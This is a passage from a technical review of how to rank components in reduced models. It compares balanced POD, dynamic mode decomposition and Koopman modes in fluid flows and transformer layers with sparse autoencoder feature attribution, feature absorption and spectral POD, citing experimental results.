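This is the LIB matrix SᵀW_gS with S = G_c^{1/2}, but with the final outputs in place of the next layer. Its eigenvalues are therefore again squared balanced singular values. For each matrix, they kept enough directions to reach 99.99% of the eigenvalue total, projected every layer onto those directions, and measured accuracy on two image datasets.

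| Directions chosen by | MNIST: number kept | MNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: number kept | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 1,024 | 96.60% | 4,608 | 54.45% |
| Covariance | 998 | 96.60% | 4,319 | 54.53% |
| Sensitivity | 661 | 96.60% | 2,199 | 54.52% |
| Both | 277 | 96.00% | 1,339 | 53.71% |

Discarding about 70% of the directions with the combined criterion lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This doesn't prove that the criterion ranks directions better than covariance does, because the two were never compared using the same number of directions. Hamadouche and Hussain also used only part of balanced truncation. They computed the balancing modes but calculated their coefficients by orthogonal projection, without the adjoint modes that accounted for most of the improvement in channel flow.

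Their main result comes from training new networks from scratch, with layer widths equal to the numbers in the last row. These networks reached 95.45% on MNIST and 54.44% on CIFAR-10, the latter with 83% fewer parameters than the original. They reuse only the widths, not the directions. Pruning the original CIFAR-10 network to the same widths and then fine-tuning it gave 55.22%. The experiment therefore supports the method as a way to choose a network's size but provides little evidence about which directions matter.

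In *From Black-Box to White-Box*, Moon (2025) linearizes a network around a single input instead of averaging over a dataset, much as balanced POD linearizes a flow around one steady state. Moon stacks the activations of all hidden layers into one state vector and uses two Jacobians, B from the input to the state and C from the state to the output. The Gramians are then BBᵀ and CᵀC, and the Hankel singular values follow from their product as before. In toy networks with a few neurons, saturating some of them reduced the largest singular value and shifted the leading mode to other neurons, so a ranking computed at one input may not hold at another.

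Moon's score for individual neurons is harder to defend. It sums each neuron's squared share of the eigenvectors of BBᵀCᵀC, weighted by singular value. When the network has one input, as in Moon's first example, B is the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue. The score then ranks neurons by how strongly the input excites them, regardless of their influence on the output.

### Influence and meaning

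One can also estimate some of a feature's effects from the model's weights, without any prompts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply a feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings to find the input tokens that tend to activate it, and its decoder direction by the output matrix to find the tokens it promotes. They also multiply the decoder direction by the next layer's attention weights to estimate the feature's influence on attention. The feature may change which tokens a token attends to (through its query) or how much attention that token receives (through its key).

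Liu and Deng called a feature semantic if its top tokens formed a coherent group, such as spellings of one word. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models were semantic, judged by the tokens they promote. They then used ablation to check the predictions on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each semantic feature with a non-semantic one that was active at the same token and matched for size, which largely removes the confound of edit size. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing the non-semantic feature did.

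The results for attention were different. Features identified from the weights as query specialists had a median effect on attention 43 to 2,161 times that of matched features, and for key specialists the ratio was 9 to 37. In most layers of the Gemma models, the features with the strongest links to attention were less likely to be semantic. A feature can therefore have a precise and important function without corresponding to any recognizable group of tokens. "Non-semantic" has a narrow meaning here, since such a feature might still respond to a meaningful kind of context. But people may not be able to say what a feature means even if it ranks high by effect. Features with the largest ablation effects also tend to reproduce poorly between training runs, so it is even riskier to draw strong conclusions from any one of them.

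The ranking depends just as much on the choice of output. A feature that redirects attention may hardly affect the log-probability of one answer, so it would rank low in the experiments of Guo and colleagues. Using the whole distribution of next tokens, as Braun and colleagues did, captures more effects, but features that affect everything a little may then rank highest. Because no output is neutral, a ranking by effect needs to state the output, prompts and edit used to produce it.

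Guo and colleagues also tested how accurate attribution remains for large edits by increasing the steering strength. In each of the 28 combinations of model and task, they checked whether the feature with the highest attribution also had the largest measured response per unit of steering.

| Size of the steering edit | Top feature correct, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 |
| The feature's largest observed activation | 16 |
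| Twice that activation | 10 |
| Five times that activation | 5 |
| Random choice | 3.3 |

Summed attributions can also mispredict the effect of ablating many features at once. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, they predicted that removing either of two ten-feature sets would make "Italian" more likely. Removing either set made it less likely, although the single features that the researchers tested on that prompt had almost the predicted effects.

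Even for single features, the accuracy of attribution varies between models. The correlation between predicted and actual ablation effects within tasks was 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B, but about 0.6 on the two Gemma models. Sarkar and Deka also found weak agreement for zero-ablation on Gemma 2 2B. A sensible compromise is to use attribution to narrow thousands of features to a few hundred, ablate those one at a time, and then test the chosen set together at the intended strength.

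## Ranking by dynamics, in flows and across the layers of a transformer

A gradient describes the effect of a small change to one particular state. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) instead describes a system's dynamics by fitting a map from each recorded state to the next. It needs only these recordings, so it also works for experiments, which have no adjoint.

### DMD step by step

The aim is to find one matrix A such that x_{k+1} ≈ A x_k for every snapshot in the record. For a flow with 100,000 state variables, A has ten billion entries, so researchers compute a small version of it in POD coordinates. Zhang, Dawson and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the dynamic mode decomposition*, describe the usual procedure:

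1. Put the snapshots x₀ to x_{m−1} in the columns of a matrix X, and their successors x₁ to x_m in the columns of X′.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and keep the r largest singular values. The columns of U are the leading POD modes.
3. Form the r × r matrix Ã = UᵀX′VΣ⁻¹, the best linear map in these coordinates.
4. Find the eigenvectors wⱼ of Ã and their eigenvalues μⱼ. The DMD modes are φⱼ = Uwⱼ.
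5. Write the first snapshot as x₀ ≈ b₁φ₁ + … + bᵣφᵣ. The prediction for step k is then xₖ ≈ b₁μ₁ᵏφ₁ + … + bᵣμᵣᵏφᵣ.

The eigenvalue μⱼ gives the change in mode j from one snapshot to the next. A mode with μ = 0.9 loses 10% of its strength per step. A complex eigenvalue also rotates the mode, so one with an angle of 36 degrees completes a cycle every ten steps. Each DMD mode therefore has a single frequency, whereas a POD mode usually mixes several, as Jovanović, Schmid and Nichols point out in *Sparsity-promoting dynamic mode decomposition* (2013). For real data, complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, and the two modes of a pair must be kept or dropped together.

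Each DMD mode has a single frequency, but the modes have no built-in order. Ahmed, San and colleagues (2022), in *Sketching Methods for Dynamic Mode Decomposition in Spherical Shallow Water Equations*, contrast this with POD, where sorting modes by eigenvalue sorts them by energy. A DMD eigenvalue measures how fast a mode changes, not how large it is. The length of an eigenvector can't rank the modes either, because it is arbitrary: doubling φⱼ and halving bⱼ leaves the prediction unchanged. Even with unit-length modes, the energies generally don't sum to the total energy, because DMD modes are generally not orthogonal.

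Step 2 still ranks directions by energy, before the dynamics play any part. If the state has a low-energy direction that later grows, the truncation may remove it, and no rule for sorting DMD modes can recover it. Keeping every singular value isn't a good solution, because the smallest ones often reflect mostly noise.

### Selection rules

Sorting by eigenvalue alone puts the fastest-growing or longest-lasting modes first, even if they are hardly present in the data. Commonly used rules therefore combine eigenvalues with amplitudes. In the table, modes have length one and the record has N snapshots.

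| Rule | Score or procedure | What it corrects | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial amplitude | \|bⱼ\| | The lack of any order | Modes that vanish after a few steps can rank first |
| Amplitude weighted by decay | \|bⱼμⱼ^(N−1)\| | Short-lived modes drop to the bottom | Only the last snapshot counts |
| Kou and Zhang's sum | \|bⱼ\| (1 + \|μⱼ\| + … + \|μⱼ\|^(N−1)) | The whole record counts | The score ignores overlap between modes |
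| Greedy selection | Add the mode that most reduces the error left by those already chosen | Overlap counts | Many fits, and early choices are final |
| Sparsity-promoting DMD | Penalize the sum of the amplitudes, then refit the survivors | Overlap counts, and one optimization weighs all modes together | The user has to tune the penalty |

Suppose a record of 50 snapshots contains two modes. Mode P starts with amplitude 10 and halves at every step, while mode Q has amplitude 1 throughout.

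| Score | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Initial amplitude | 10 | 1 |
| Amplitude at the last snapshot | 0.00000000000002 | 1 |
| Kou and Zhang's sum | 20 | 50 |
| Sum of squared amplitudes (energy) | 133 | 50 |

P ranks first by initial amplitude, but Kou and Zhang's sum reverses the order. Squaring the amplitudes before adding them puts P first again, because squaring gives extra weight to its few large values. P would also have the larger sum without squaring if the record had fewer than 20 snapshots.

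Ahmed and colleagues list another rule, which multiplies the initial amplitude by e^σ + e^(−σ), where σ is the growth or decay rate. This factor is equally large for fast growth and fast decay, so the rule promotes short-lived modes like P, whereas weighting by decay demotes them. The better rule depends on whether one wants to explain the start of the record or its later course.

Weiner and Semaan (2022), in *A robust dynamic mode decomposition methodology for an airfoil undergoing transonic shock*, tested how reliably some of these rules find a mode that is known to exist. They used data from a project partner's simulation of an airfoil at 0.72 times the speed of sound, where a shock wave moves back and forth along the wing in a regular rhythm called buffet. From 200 snapshots covering two buffet cycles, they computed DMD with many values of r between 5 and 200 and checked whether the top-ranked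 mode had the buffet frequency. With ordinary DMD, ranking by initial amplitude found the buffet mode only occasionally, since noise produces modes that start large and decay at once. Kou and Zhang's sum was more reliable. Results improved further when the researchers chose the amplitudes to fit the whole record, by minimizing

J(b) = Σₖ ‖xₖ − Σⱼ bⱼμⱼᵏφⱼ‖²,

instead of fitting only the first snapshot. A good part of the unreliability had therefore come from the way they measured the amplitudes.

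Greedy selection uses the same kind of error but recomputes it for each candidate mode. Weiner and Semaan estimate that choosing k of r modes takes about kr evaluations, so choosing 20 of 200 takes around 4,000. *Parsimonious Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Das, Marzocca and Levinski, 2024) uses a version called orthogonal matching pursuit, which takes less computation because each step adds the mode that best matches the remaining error, without a trial fit for every candidate.

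Jovanović and colleagues instead minimize

J(b) + γ(|b₁| + … + |bᵣ|),

where a larger γ sets more amplitudes to zero. The penalty is the same as in an ordinary SAE, and it has the same side effect of shrinking the amplitudes that remain. They remove the shrinkage by fixing the selected modes and minimizing J again without the penalty. Their problem is easier than training an SAE because the modes are already known. The objective is convex, so a solver can find its global minimum, while an SAE has to learn its directions at the same time and has no such guarantee. Like POD, the method also selects modes once for the whole record, not anew for each token.

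The method selects sensible modes when the data has a clear rhythm. *Symmetry-reduced low-dimensional representation of large-scale dynamics in the asymptotic suction boundary layer* (2023) reports that, for an oscillating flow structure, the method keeps a constant mode, the fundamental frequency and its harmonics. Das and colleagues find it less dependable on noisy data, where it tends to keep too many modes, and they note that suitable values of γ vary drastically between systems. Weiner and Semaan saw no advantage over Kou and Zhang's sum with amplitudes fitted to the whole record.

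All five rules in the table measure how much a mode contributes to the recorded data. The modes come from the dynamics, but the rules are closer to ranking them by energy than by downstream effect.

### Nearly parallel modes

Zhang and colleagues show with three modes how badly amplitudes can mislead:

v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0, 1, 0), v₃ = (0, 1, ε).

If ε is tiny, v₂ and v₃ are almost parallel. Now expand the state x₀ = (1, 0, ζ) in these modes:

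x₀ = v₁ − (ζ/ε)v₂ + (ζ/ε)v₃.

With ζ = 0.001 and ε = 0.000001, the amplitudes are 1, −1,000 and 1,000. Ranking by amplitude puts v₁ last. But v₂ and v₃ cancel almost completely, together contributing only (0, 0, 0.001). Keeping only v₂ and v₃ leaves an error of length 1, about the same as keeping none of the three, while keeping only v₁ leaves an error of length 0.001.

Kou and Zhang's sum does not help here. If the three eigenvalues are equal, it multiplies every amplitude by the same factor, so the order stays wrong. Greedy selection chooses v₁ first, because v₁ reduces the error most. Sparsity-promoting DMD also drops the pair unless γ is very small, because the penalty on two amplitudes of 1,000 is large and the pair removes very little error.

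SAE features can cancel too, but only if their directions oppose each other, as in the earlier example of two directions with a cosine of −0.9. DMD modes can cancel even when they are parallel, because their amplitudes can have opposite signs.

But large amplitudes that cancel aren't always an artifact. Suppose v₂ shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step and v₃ by a factor of 0.5. The two cancel at the start, but v₃ soon becomes too small to cancel v₂. The second coordinate, which begins at zero, reaches about −600 after three steps. This is non-normal growth again, and it starts from the 0.001 in the third coordinate. Keeping only v₁ would reproduce the first snapshot very well but miss the growth entirely. Fitting the amplitudes to the entire record helps to distinguish real growth from an artifact, because the later snapshots show whether the growth happened.

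### Depth as time

Jovanović and colleagues remark that the snapshots in DMD can be ordered in time, along a direction in space, or along a curved path that follows the flow. For a transformer, the snapshots can be the activation vectors at successive layers.

A linear map between raw activations may be too simple, since the layers are nonlinear. The usual remedy rests on the Koopman operator, which acts on functions of the state instead of the state itself. If F is the map from one state to the next, the operator turns a function g(x) into g(F(x)). This operation is linear in g even if F is nonlinear. For example, let

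x₁ → 0.9x₁, x₂ → 0.5x₂ + x₁².

The second rule is nonlinear. But if we add s = x₁² as a third coordinate, then s → 0.81s, and (x₁, x₂, s) evolves linearly with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. For most systems, no finite list of functions makes the evolution exactly linear, so researchers choose a list Ψ(x) and accept some error.

Dhor and Chen apply this to transformers. Their list combines leading principal components with random Fourier features, which are waves with randomly chosen directions and frequencies. At each layer they studied, they fit

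Ψ(x_{ℓ+1}) ≈ AΨ(x_ℓ) + Bu_ℓ,

where u_ℓ is the output of the attention sublayer. Their main interest is in the eigenvalues of A, because these don't change if one rewrites the functions in Ψ in another basis. They prove that the estimated eigenvalues converge at the best possible rate, with errors proportional to M^(−1/2) for M samples. In practice, the largest discrepancy between two halves of the data fell with an exponent of −0.506 on Qwen3 8B, close to the prediction. On GPT-2 small the exponent was −0.286, so four times as much data reduced the discrepancy by only a third.

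One result suggests that the eigenvalues describe a real property of the models. Activation vectors tend to get longer with depth, and when Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of their length to Ψ, the largest growing eigenvalue was close to the measured growth per layer. It was 1.137 for GPT-2 small (measured growth 1.111), 1.107 for Gemma 2 2B (1.077) and 1.291 for Qwen3 8B (1.326).

### Why variance directions and dynamical modes differ

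Dhor and Chen also prove that principal components and dynamical modes can't all be the same directions if the fitted system is non-normal. The theorem applies to a stable linear system with distinct eigenvalues, driven by random inputs uncorrelated from step to step. Principal components are orthogonal, so if every one of them were an eigenvector of A, then A would have a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors and so would be normal.

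This theorem applies equally to a linearized flow and to a linear model of a transformer. It guarantees only that at least one principal component differs from every mode, and the only property of principal components the argument uses is that they are orthogonal. How far the principal components differ from the modes depends on the system.

One measure of this is the condition number of the matrix whose columns are the modes. It equals 1 for orthogonal modes of length one and grows as modes become nearly parallel. Dhor and Chen report 78.7 for GPT-2 small, 38.2 for Gemma 2 2B and 494.7 for Qwen3 8B. Unlike the eigenvalues, the condition number depends on the choice of coordinates. It also depends on the fit, and their convergence tests list different values of 236.5, 130.0 and 53.2. All of these are far above 1, so the theorem applies, but the exact values shouldn't be relied on much.

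A two-variable system shows how large the difference can become:

A = [0.9, c; 0, 0.5].

The second variable affects the first with strength c, but the first does not affect the second, much like the one-way coupling in the channel. As c increases, both modes turn toward the first axis. So does the leading principal component, because the first variable has nearly all the variance. The other principal component turns toward the second axis, and when the condition number is about 500, it lies 89.7 degrees from the nearest mode.

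The direction with the most variance is close to both modes, so the disagreement is about the low-variance direction, where growth begins. Ranking the modes wouldn't find that direction either, since neither mode points along it. It shows up in the vectors used to read off the modes' amplitudes, which both turn toward the second axis. The same was true of balanced POD in the channel, where the patterns matched those of POD but the vectors used to read off their amplitudes did not.

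### Koopman modes in a known circuit

Dhor and Chen tested whether the modes are useful for explaining a well-studied behavior of GPT-2 small. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads responsible, which form the indirect-object-identification circuit. The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other. It averaged 3.23 over 4,096 prompts.

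The researchers removed directions from the activations at layer 9 and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared.

| Directions removed | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 60% | 67% |
| Koopman modes with the highest attribution | 25% | 41% |
| Random directions | At most 7% | At most 7% |

The modes did much better than chance, but the energy-based directions did even better. Part of their advantage may come from the size of the edits, as in the robot experiments. The modes also didn't isolate the known parts of the circuit. Some of the circuit's heads copy the correct name, and even 96 of the 128 modes covered the directions those heads write only about twice as well as a random subspace would.

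The selected modes were also unstable. When Dhor and Chen repeated the calculation on independent data and compared the spaces spanned by the 16 top-ranked modes, the median agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 means identical. Eigenvalues can therefore be reproducible even when the modes a researcher would select are not. Nearly parallel modes make this more likely, because a small change in the data can rotate them or shift amplitude from one to the other.

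Predicting a later layer is a fairer test for dynamical modes. Dhor and Chen used a few directions at layer ℓ to predict the full activation vector at layer ℓ + k. They scored each set of directions on a scale where 0 is the best possible set of that size and 1 is a random subspace. Principal components scored 0.48 better than Koopman modes when predicting one layer ahead, but only 0.12 better at nine layers ahead. The gap shrank steadily as k increased, for every starting layer.

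This fits the fluid result that energy is a good criterion for the present state and a poorer one for the future. But Koopman modes never overtook principal components, even in a test based on behavior. In that test, removing 32 directions at layer 9 and at every later layer reduced the logit difference by 27% for the modes and 34% for principal components. Nobody has yet shown that ranking by these modes selects better directions than ranking by variance, even for a question about later layers.

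### When the selection rule decides the result

Dhor and Chen then used SAE features as the functions in Ψ. They asked whether the features active at one layer, together with the attention input, predict the same features at the next layer. If they do, the dictionary is closed under the dynamics, and its eigenvalues have a clear meaning. Ordinary SAE training doesn't encourage this, because its loss involves only one layer.

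Public SAEs have tens of thousands of features, but the test used 32 at a time for its main results. The researchers chose the features that fire most often. The table gives the prediction error as a fraction of the size of what they predicted.

| Model | Principal components and Fourier features | Random directions | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.301 | 0.350 | 0.636 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.177 | 0.447 | 0.544 |
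| Qwen3 8B | 0.154 | 0.382 | 0.524 |

SAE features came last on every model. The researchers had stated in advance that this order should hold in at least 80% of their 75 test conditions, but it held in 49%. The rule for selecting features caused this result.

| How the SAE features were selected | Median error relative to principal components and Fourier features |
|---|---|
| Highest firing frequency | 2.05 times |
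| At random among live features | 1.70 times |
| Highest mean activation | 1.36 times |
| Highest variance of activation | 0.70 times |
| Greedily, for variance explained | 0.63 times |

With either variance-based rule, SAE features did better than the comparison dictionary in every condition. Dhor and Chen explain that features selected this way approximate a set of principal components, which also make up the linear part of the comparison dictionary. A claim that SAE features do or don't follow the dynamics is therefore incomplete without the ranking used to choose them.

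Scaling had a similar effect. SAE activations are mostly zero, which makes them easy to predict. Before the researchers rescaled every dictionary to have uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, the frequently firing features of GPT-2 small had an error of 0.287, lower than either alternative.

One can also train the dictionary to be closed. Dhor and Chen added the prediction error to the loss of a TopK SAE on GPT-2 small, keeping the number of active features fixed. At the best setting, the prediction error fell from 0.438 to 0.333, and the eigenvalues from two halves of the data agreed 41% more closely. But the unexplained variance rose from 22% to 26%, and the share of live features fell from 77% to 58%. Dictionaries from different training runs also resembled each other less.

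### Topic fingerprints

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, use DMD to compare how a model processes different subjects. They took 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and recorded the hidden states of Qwen2.5 3B at every layer. For each subject they fitted one linear map to all the transitions, with no separate term for attention. They then ranked the resulting modes by

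eⱼ = ‖φⱼ‖ · ‖βⱼ‖,

where βⱼ lists the coefficients of mode j over all prompts and layers. This is the square root of the mode's total energy, so the method applies an energy ranking to dynamical modes. The space spanned by the top 50 is the subject's fingerprint, and the angles between two such spaces measure how much they differ.

The fingerprints identify subjects. When Kayal and Dashti split each subject's questions in half and computed a fingerprint for each half, the two matched each other 97% of the time. This is compatible with the low agreement of 0.29 between selected modes in GPT-2 small, because a fingerprint only has to be closer to the one from the same subject's other half than to 56 others. For 72% of subjects, the nearest other subject's fingerprint belonged to the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24% by chance. Unexpectedly, econometrics, computer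 security and college computer science all had machine learning among their nearest neighbors.

It is less clear that the dynamics are responsible. Results for different fingerprint sizes bear on this.

| Modes kept | Nearest neighbor in the same category | Shares a close neighbor with a ranking by subject names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 50 | 72% | 75% |
| 100 (all) | 72% | 74% |

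When the fingerprint uses all 100 modes, neither their ranking nor the individual eigenvectors affect it, because any basis of the same space gives the same fingerprint. The fitted map produces that space from the 100 leading principal directions of the hidden states, so the principal directions alone might work just as well. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not compare their fingerprints with static fingerprints of this kind. They also did not intervene on the modes, so the study does not show that the modes causally affect the model's answers.

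The researchers did include a useful baseline for prediction, which was to copy the current layer's state. On five subjects, the linear map predicted the next layer's state with an average error of 19.0% of its length, compared with 24.5% for copying. Most of the map's accuracy therefore comes from the similarity between consecutive layers' states, and fitting the map reduces the remaining error by about 22%. For the middle layers, the researchers report that the map explains about 99% of the variance, but they compute this as one minus the squared error. By the same formula, copying's average error of 24.5% already corresponds to 94%.

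Their comparison with a nonlinear method doesn't show whether a better choice of nonlinear functions would help. The best version of the method had an error of 64%, far worse than copying the state, so it evidently failed to fit the data.

### How far the analogy holds

A transformer's layers don't share a single law, although DMD assumes they do. Dhor and Chen measured how much this matters by comparing separate fits with one fit for all layers. They also compared the eigenvalues of adjacent layers, expressing the differences as multiples of the discrepancy expected from sampling alone.

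| Model | Error, one fit per layer | Error, one fit for all layers | Difference between adjacent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.263 | 0.433 | 3.2 times sampling error |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.326 | 0.417 | 12.0 times |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.244 | 0.291 | 6.1 times |

Kayal and Dashti's single map is accurate in the middle of the network but explains none of the variance in the first transition and 73% in the last. The two studies' results for the middle layers are compatible because they measure error differently. Kayal and Dashti compare the error with the length of the whole state, most of which a layer leaves unchanged. Dhor and Chen rescale the coordinates, so errors in low-variance directions count as much as any others.

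Fitting each layer separately improves the predictions but removes much of the meaning of an eigenvalue. In a flow, a mode with eigenvalue μ has changed by μᵏ after k steps. If every layer has a different matrix, an eigenvector of one is generally not an eigenvector of the next. Consider two layers that act on a pair of numbers:

Layer 1: (x₁, x₂) → (2x₂, 0). Layer 2: (x₁, x₂) → (0, 2x₁).

Both eigenvalues of each layer are zero. In a flow, this would mean that every state becomes zero within two steps, but the two layers together turn (x₁, x₂) into (0, 4x₂). An eigenvalue of one layer is measured much as in a flow, but it can't be relied on as a growth rate through the whole network.

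Transformers also have few layers for a mode to grow or decay over. GPT-2 small has 12 and Qwen3 8B has 36, while a simulation can run for thousands of steps. More prompts supply more transitions but not more layers, and eigenvalues matter most over many steps. A mode that keeps 95% of its strength per step has almost vanished after a few hundred steps of a flow, but it still has 54% after 12 layers. In the earlier example, mode P would have a larger sum than mode Q over 12 steps, so the reversal would not occur. Temporary growth from nearly parallel modes can also last for much of the network's depth, and individual eigenvalues don't reveal it.

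A token's attention output also depends partly on that token's own state, so it is not purely an outside input. Some combinations of the two are strongly correlated (0.82, 0.96 and 0.95 on the three models), but overall the state explains only 8%, 22% and 16% of the variance in the attention output. Removing that part before fitting still moved the eigenvalues by 5 to 9 times the sampling error, so two reasonable definitions of an outside input give measurably different dynamics.

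The choice matters for interventions. If a researcher adds a direction to a token's activations at one layer, the outputs of later attention sublayers change, both at that token and at later ones. A forecast that uses only powers of A holds these outputs fixed, while backpropagation includes their change to first order because the gradient passes through the attention sublayers.

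## Checking for mixed modes and mixed features

Energy, sensitivity and growth rate each score a single component, so a ranking is easiest to interpret if each component represents one process. Components are mixed when one combines several distinct processes, or when several share one process. A mixed component still has a score, but it isn't the score of any particular process.

### Two patterns 45 degrees apart

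POD can be relied on to return a flow's original patterns only if those patterns are orthogonal, their coefficients are uncorrelated and their energies differ. (With equal energies, any rotation of the modes is equally good.) Overlapping patterns break the first condition. Suppose two processes have unit-length patterns p₁ and p₂ that are 45 degrees apart, so that x = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂, and that c₁ and c₂ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. Then R = p₁p₁ᵀ + p₂p₂ᵀ, and because ⟨p₁, p₂⟩ = 0.707,

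R(p₁ + p₂) = 1.707 (p₁ + p₂), R(p₁ − p₂) = 0.293 (p₁ − p₂).

The POD modes point along the sum and the difference of the two patterns. The leading mode, along the sum, holds 1.707/2 = 85% of the variance but matches neither process, since it lies 22.5 degrees from each pattern. Keeping more modes doesn't help, because POD modes are orthogonal to each other and p₁ and p₂ are not.

Better scores for mixed modes don't solve the problem either. Suppose an output depends only on the second process, so y = c₂. In terms of the POD coefficients, y = 0.54a₁ − 1.31a₂. The first mode has more energy, the second changes y more per unit of its coefficient, and each accounts for exactly half the variance of y. We can't tell from any of these numbers that only one of the processes affects the output.

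If c₁ and c₂ are Gaussian, no method can recover p₁ and p₂ from shuffled snapshots, because infinitely many other pairs of patterns produce the same distribution of states. Separating the processes requires extra information, such as their timing or the fact that they rarely occur together.

Leask and McDonell (2019), in *On the Physical Interpretation of Proper Orthogonal Decomposition and Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, likewise point out that POD has no mechanism for separating overlapping processes. In their simplest test, one process was spread over several modes. They filmed a smooth jet of methanol with no visible motion and computed POD without subtracting the average. The first mode showed the steady jet and held 98.2% of the energy, but two more modes stood out from the rest. Both had frequency content similar to the first mode's, and one was a noisier, inverted copy of it. Counting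 the modes that stand out would therefore suggest three processes instead of one.

### Separating processes by frequency

POD ignores the order of the snapshots, so a single mode can combine motions at very different frequencies. Towne, Schmidt and Colonius (2017), in *Spectral proper orthogonal decomposition and its relationship to dynamic mode decomposition*, show that POD coefficients are uncorrelated only at the same instant. At different times, the coefficient of one mode may be correlated with that of another. Spectral POD, which goes back to Lumley, avoids this by computing separate modes for each frequency:

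1. Cut the record into blocks of equal length, usually overlapping, and taper the ends of each block.
2. Take the Fourier transform of each block in time, which gives one complex-valued pattern per frequency.
3. For a given frequency, put the patterns from all the blocks in the columns of a matrix.
4. Compute the POD of that matrix, and repeat for the other frequencies.

(Some researchers use the same name for a different method, which smooths the correlation matrix along its diagonals.)

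Towne and colleagues applied ordinary and spectral POD to a simulated turbulent jet at 0.4 times the speed of sound. The energies of the ordinary POD modes fell slowly from one mode to the next. The first ten or so mostly described motions too slow to matter for jet noise, and later ones looked disorganized because each combined many time scales. The spectral POD modes were orderly wave packets. At a Strouhal number of 0.6 (frequency times nozzle diameter, divided by jet speed), the leading mode held about 22% of the energy, far more than the next one.

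They also tested the method on a linear model of growing disturbances, for which they could compute the patterns that the system amplifies most. When they drove the model with noise uncorrelated in space and time, the first 12 spectral POD modes at the peak frequency nearly matched those patterns, and the modes' energies matched the amplification. Under such forcing, ranking the modes at one frequency by energy therefore also ranks them by how much the system amplifies them. The modes and patterns no longer matched when the forcing was correlated in space.

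Spectral POD needs more data than ordinary POD because its estimates converge only when averaged over many blocks. The jet record's 10,000 snapshots gave 78 blocks of 256 snapshots and a spacing of about 0.05 between Strouhal numbers. Longer blocks would resolve frequencies more finely, but there would be fewer of them, so the modes would be noisier. The method also assumes that the flow's statistics don't change over time. A brief event contains many frequencies, so spectral POD spreads it over many modes.

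Multiscale POD uses a few wide frequency bands instead. In *Multi-Scale Proper Orthogonal Decomposition of Complex Fluid Flows*, Mendez, Balabane and Buchlin (2018) start from XᵀX, the matrix used in the method of snapshots to measure how similar each pair of snapshots is. They filter this matrix into bands chosen by the user, compute the eigenvectors of each band separately, and merge the results into one list sorted by energy. Finally, they correct small departures from orthogonality.

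One test of multiscale POD used three identical bumps in different places, pulsing at frequencies of 0.1, 7 and 15 with equal energy. Three ordinary POD modes reconstructed the data perfectly, but each mode was a mixture of the bumps. With band edges at 0.4, 10 and 20, multiscale POD recovered each bump and how it changed over time. A plain Fourier transform needed up to 150 modes to bring the error below 10%.

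The method also worked on measurements of an air jet hitting a flat plate. The second POD mode combined a slow pulsation along the plate with faster vortices in the free jet, and the ninth combined three mechanisms. Multiscale POD with three band edges gave very similar modes without the mixing.

The user has to choose the bands. Two processes in the same band can still mix, because the method is ordinary POD within each band. Sudden events leave traces in every band. Mendez and colleagues warn that narrower bands can move processes with a narrow range of frequencies up the ranking. With one frequency per band, the method becomes a Fourier transform.

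Computing time was another drawback. For the air jet, it rose from 16 seconds for POD to 52 with three bands and 595 with fifty. *A Fast Spectral Formulation of the Multiscale Proper Orthogonal Decomposition* (Belda, Schena and colleagues, 2026) made the method up to 100 times faster by using bands that don't overlap, so each eigenvalue problem involves only the frequencies in its own band. This version loses some of the signal near the band edges, so it no longer reconstructs the data exactly, and it produces slightly stronger spurious oscillations around sudden events. On a cylinder wake at a Reynolds number of about 5,000, its modes differed from the original method's by a few percent, mostly where the flow fluctuated little.

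### What sparsity repairs

An SAE uses the rarity of each pattern as its extra information. Suppose c₁ and c₂ in the 45-degree example are each nonzero 1% of the time, independently. The POD modes stay the same, because the covariance matrix has the same form. But almost every nonzero state now lies along p₁ or p₂, and an SAE can place a feature on each. The sparsity penalty favors these features because they represent the state p₁ with a single coefficient of 1, while its POD coefficients are 0.92 and 0.38, which add up to 1.31.

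Problems start with concepts that do occur together. The penalty rewards the SAE for using fewer features, whether or not fewer concepts are present.

### Absorption and splitting

Some concepts imply others. For example, whenever the word "short" appears, so does a word that starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that an SAE can build the general concept into the specific feature, so that the general feature stays off when the specific one fires. They call this feature absorption.

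Suppose a parent concept with direction f₀ occurs on 25% of tokens. A child concept with direction f₁ occurs on 5% of tokens, always together with the parent. The directions are orthogonal and have length one, and both concepts always have strength 1. Two solutions reconstruct the data perfectly:

| | One feature per concept | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the child's feature | f₁ | (f₀ + f₁)/√2 |
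| Active features when the child occurs | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of their activations | 2 | 1.41 |
| Share of tokens on which the parent's feature fires | 25% | 20% |
| Energy of the parent's feature | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Energy of the child's feature | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Absorption has the lower penalty, so training tends to produce it. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on data with these frequencies and found absorption. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered them correctly.

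Absorption doubles the child's energy and lowers the parent's. With five such children that never fire on the same token, the parent's feature would have no tokens to fire on, even though the concept would be just as common. Ranking by effect is also misleading, because ablating the parent's feature has no effect on tokens where a child has absorbed it.

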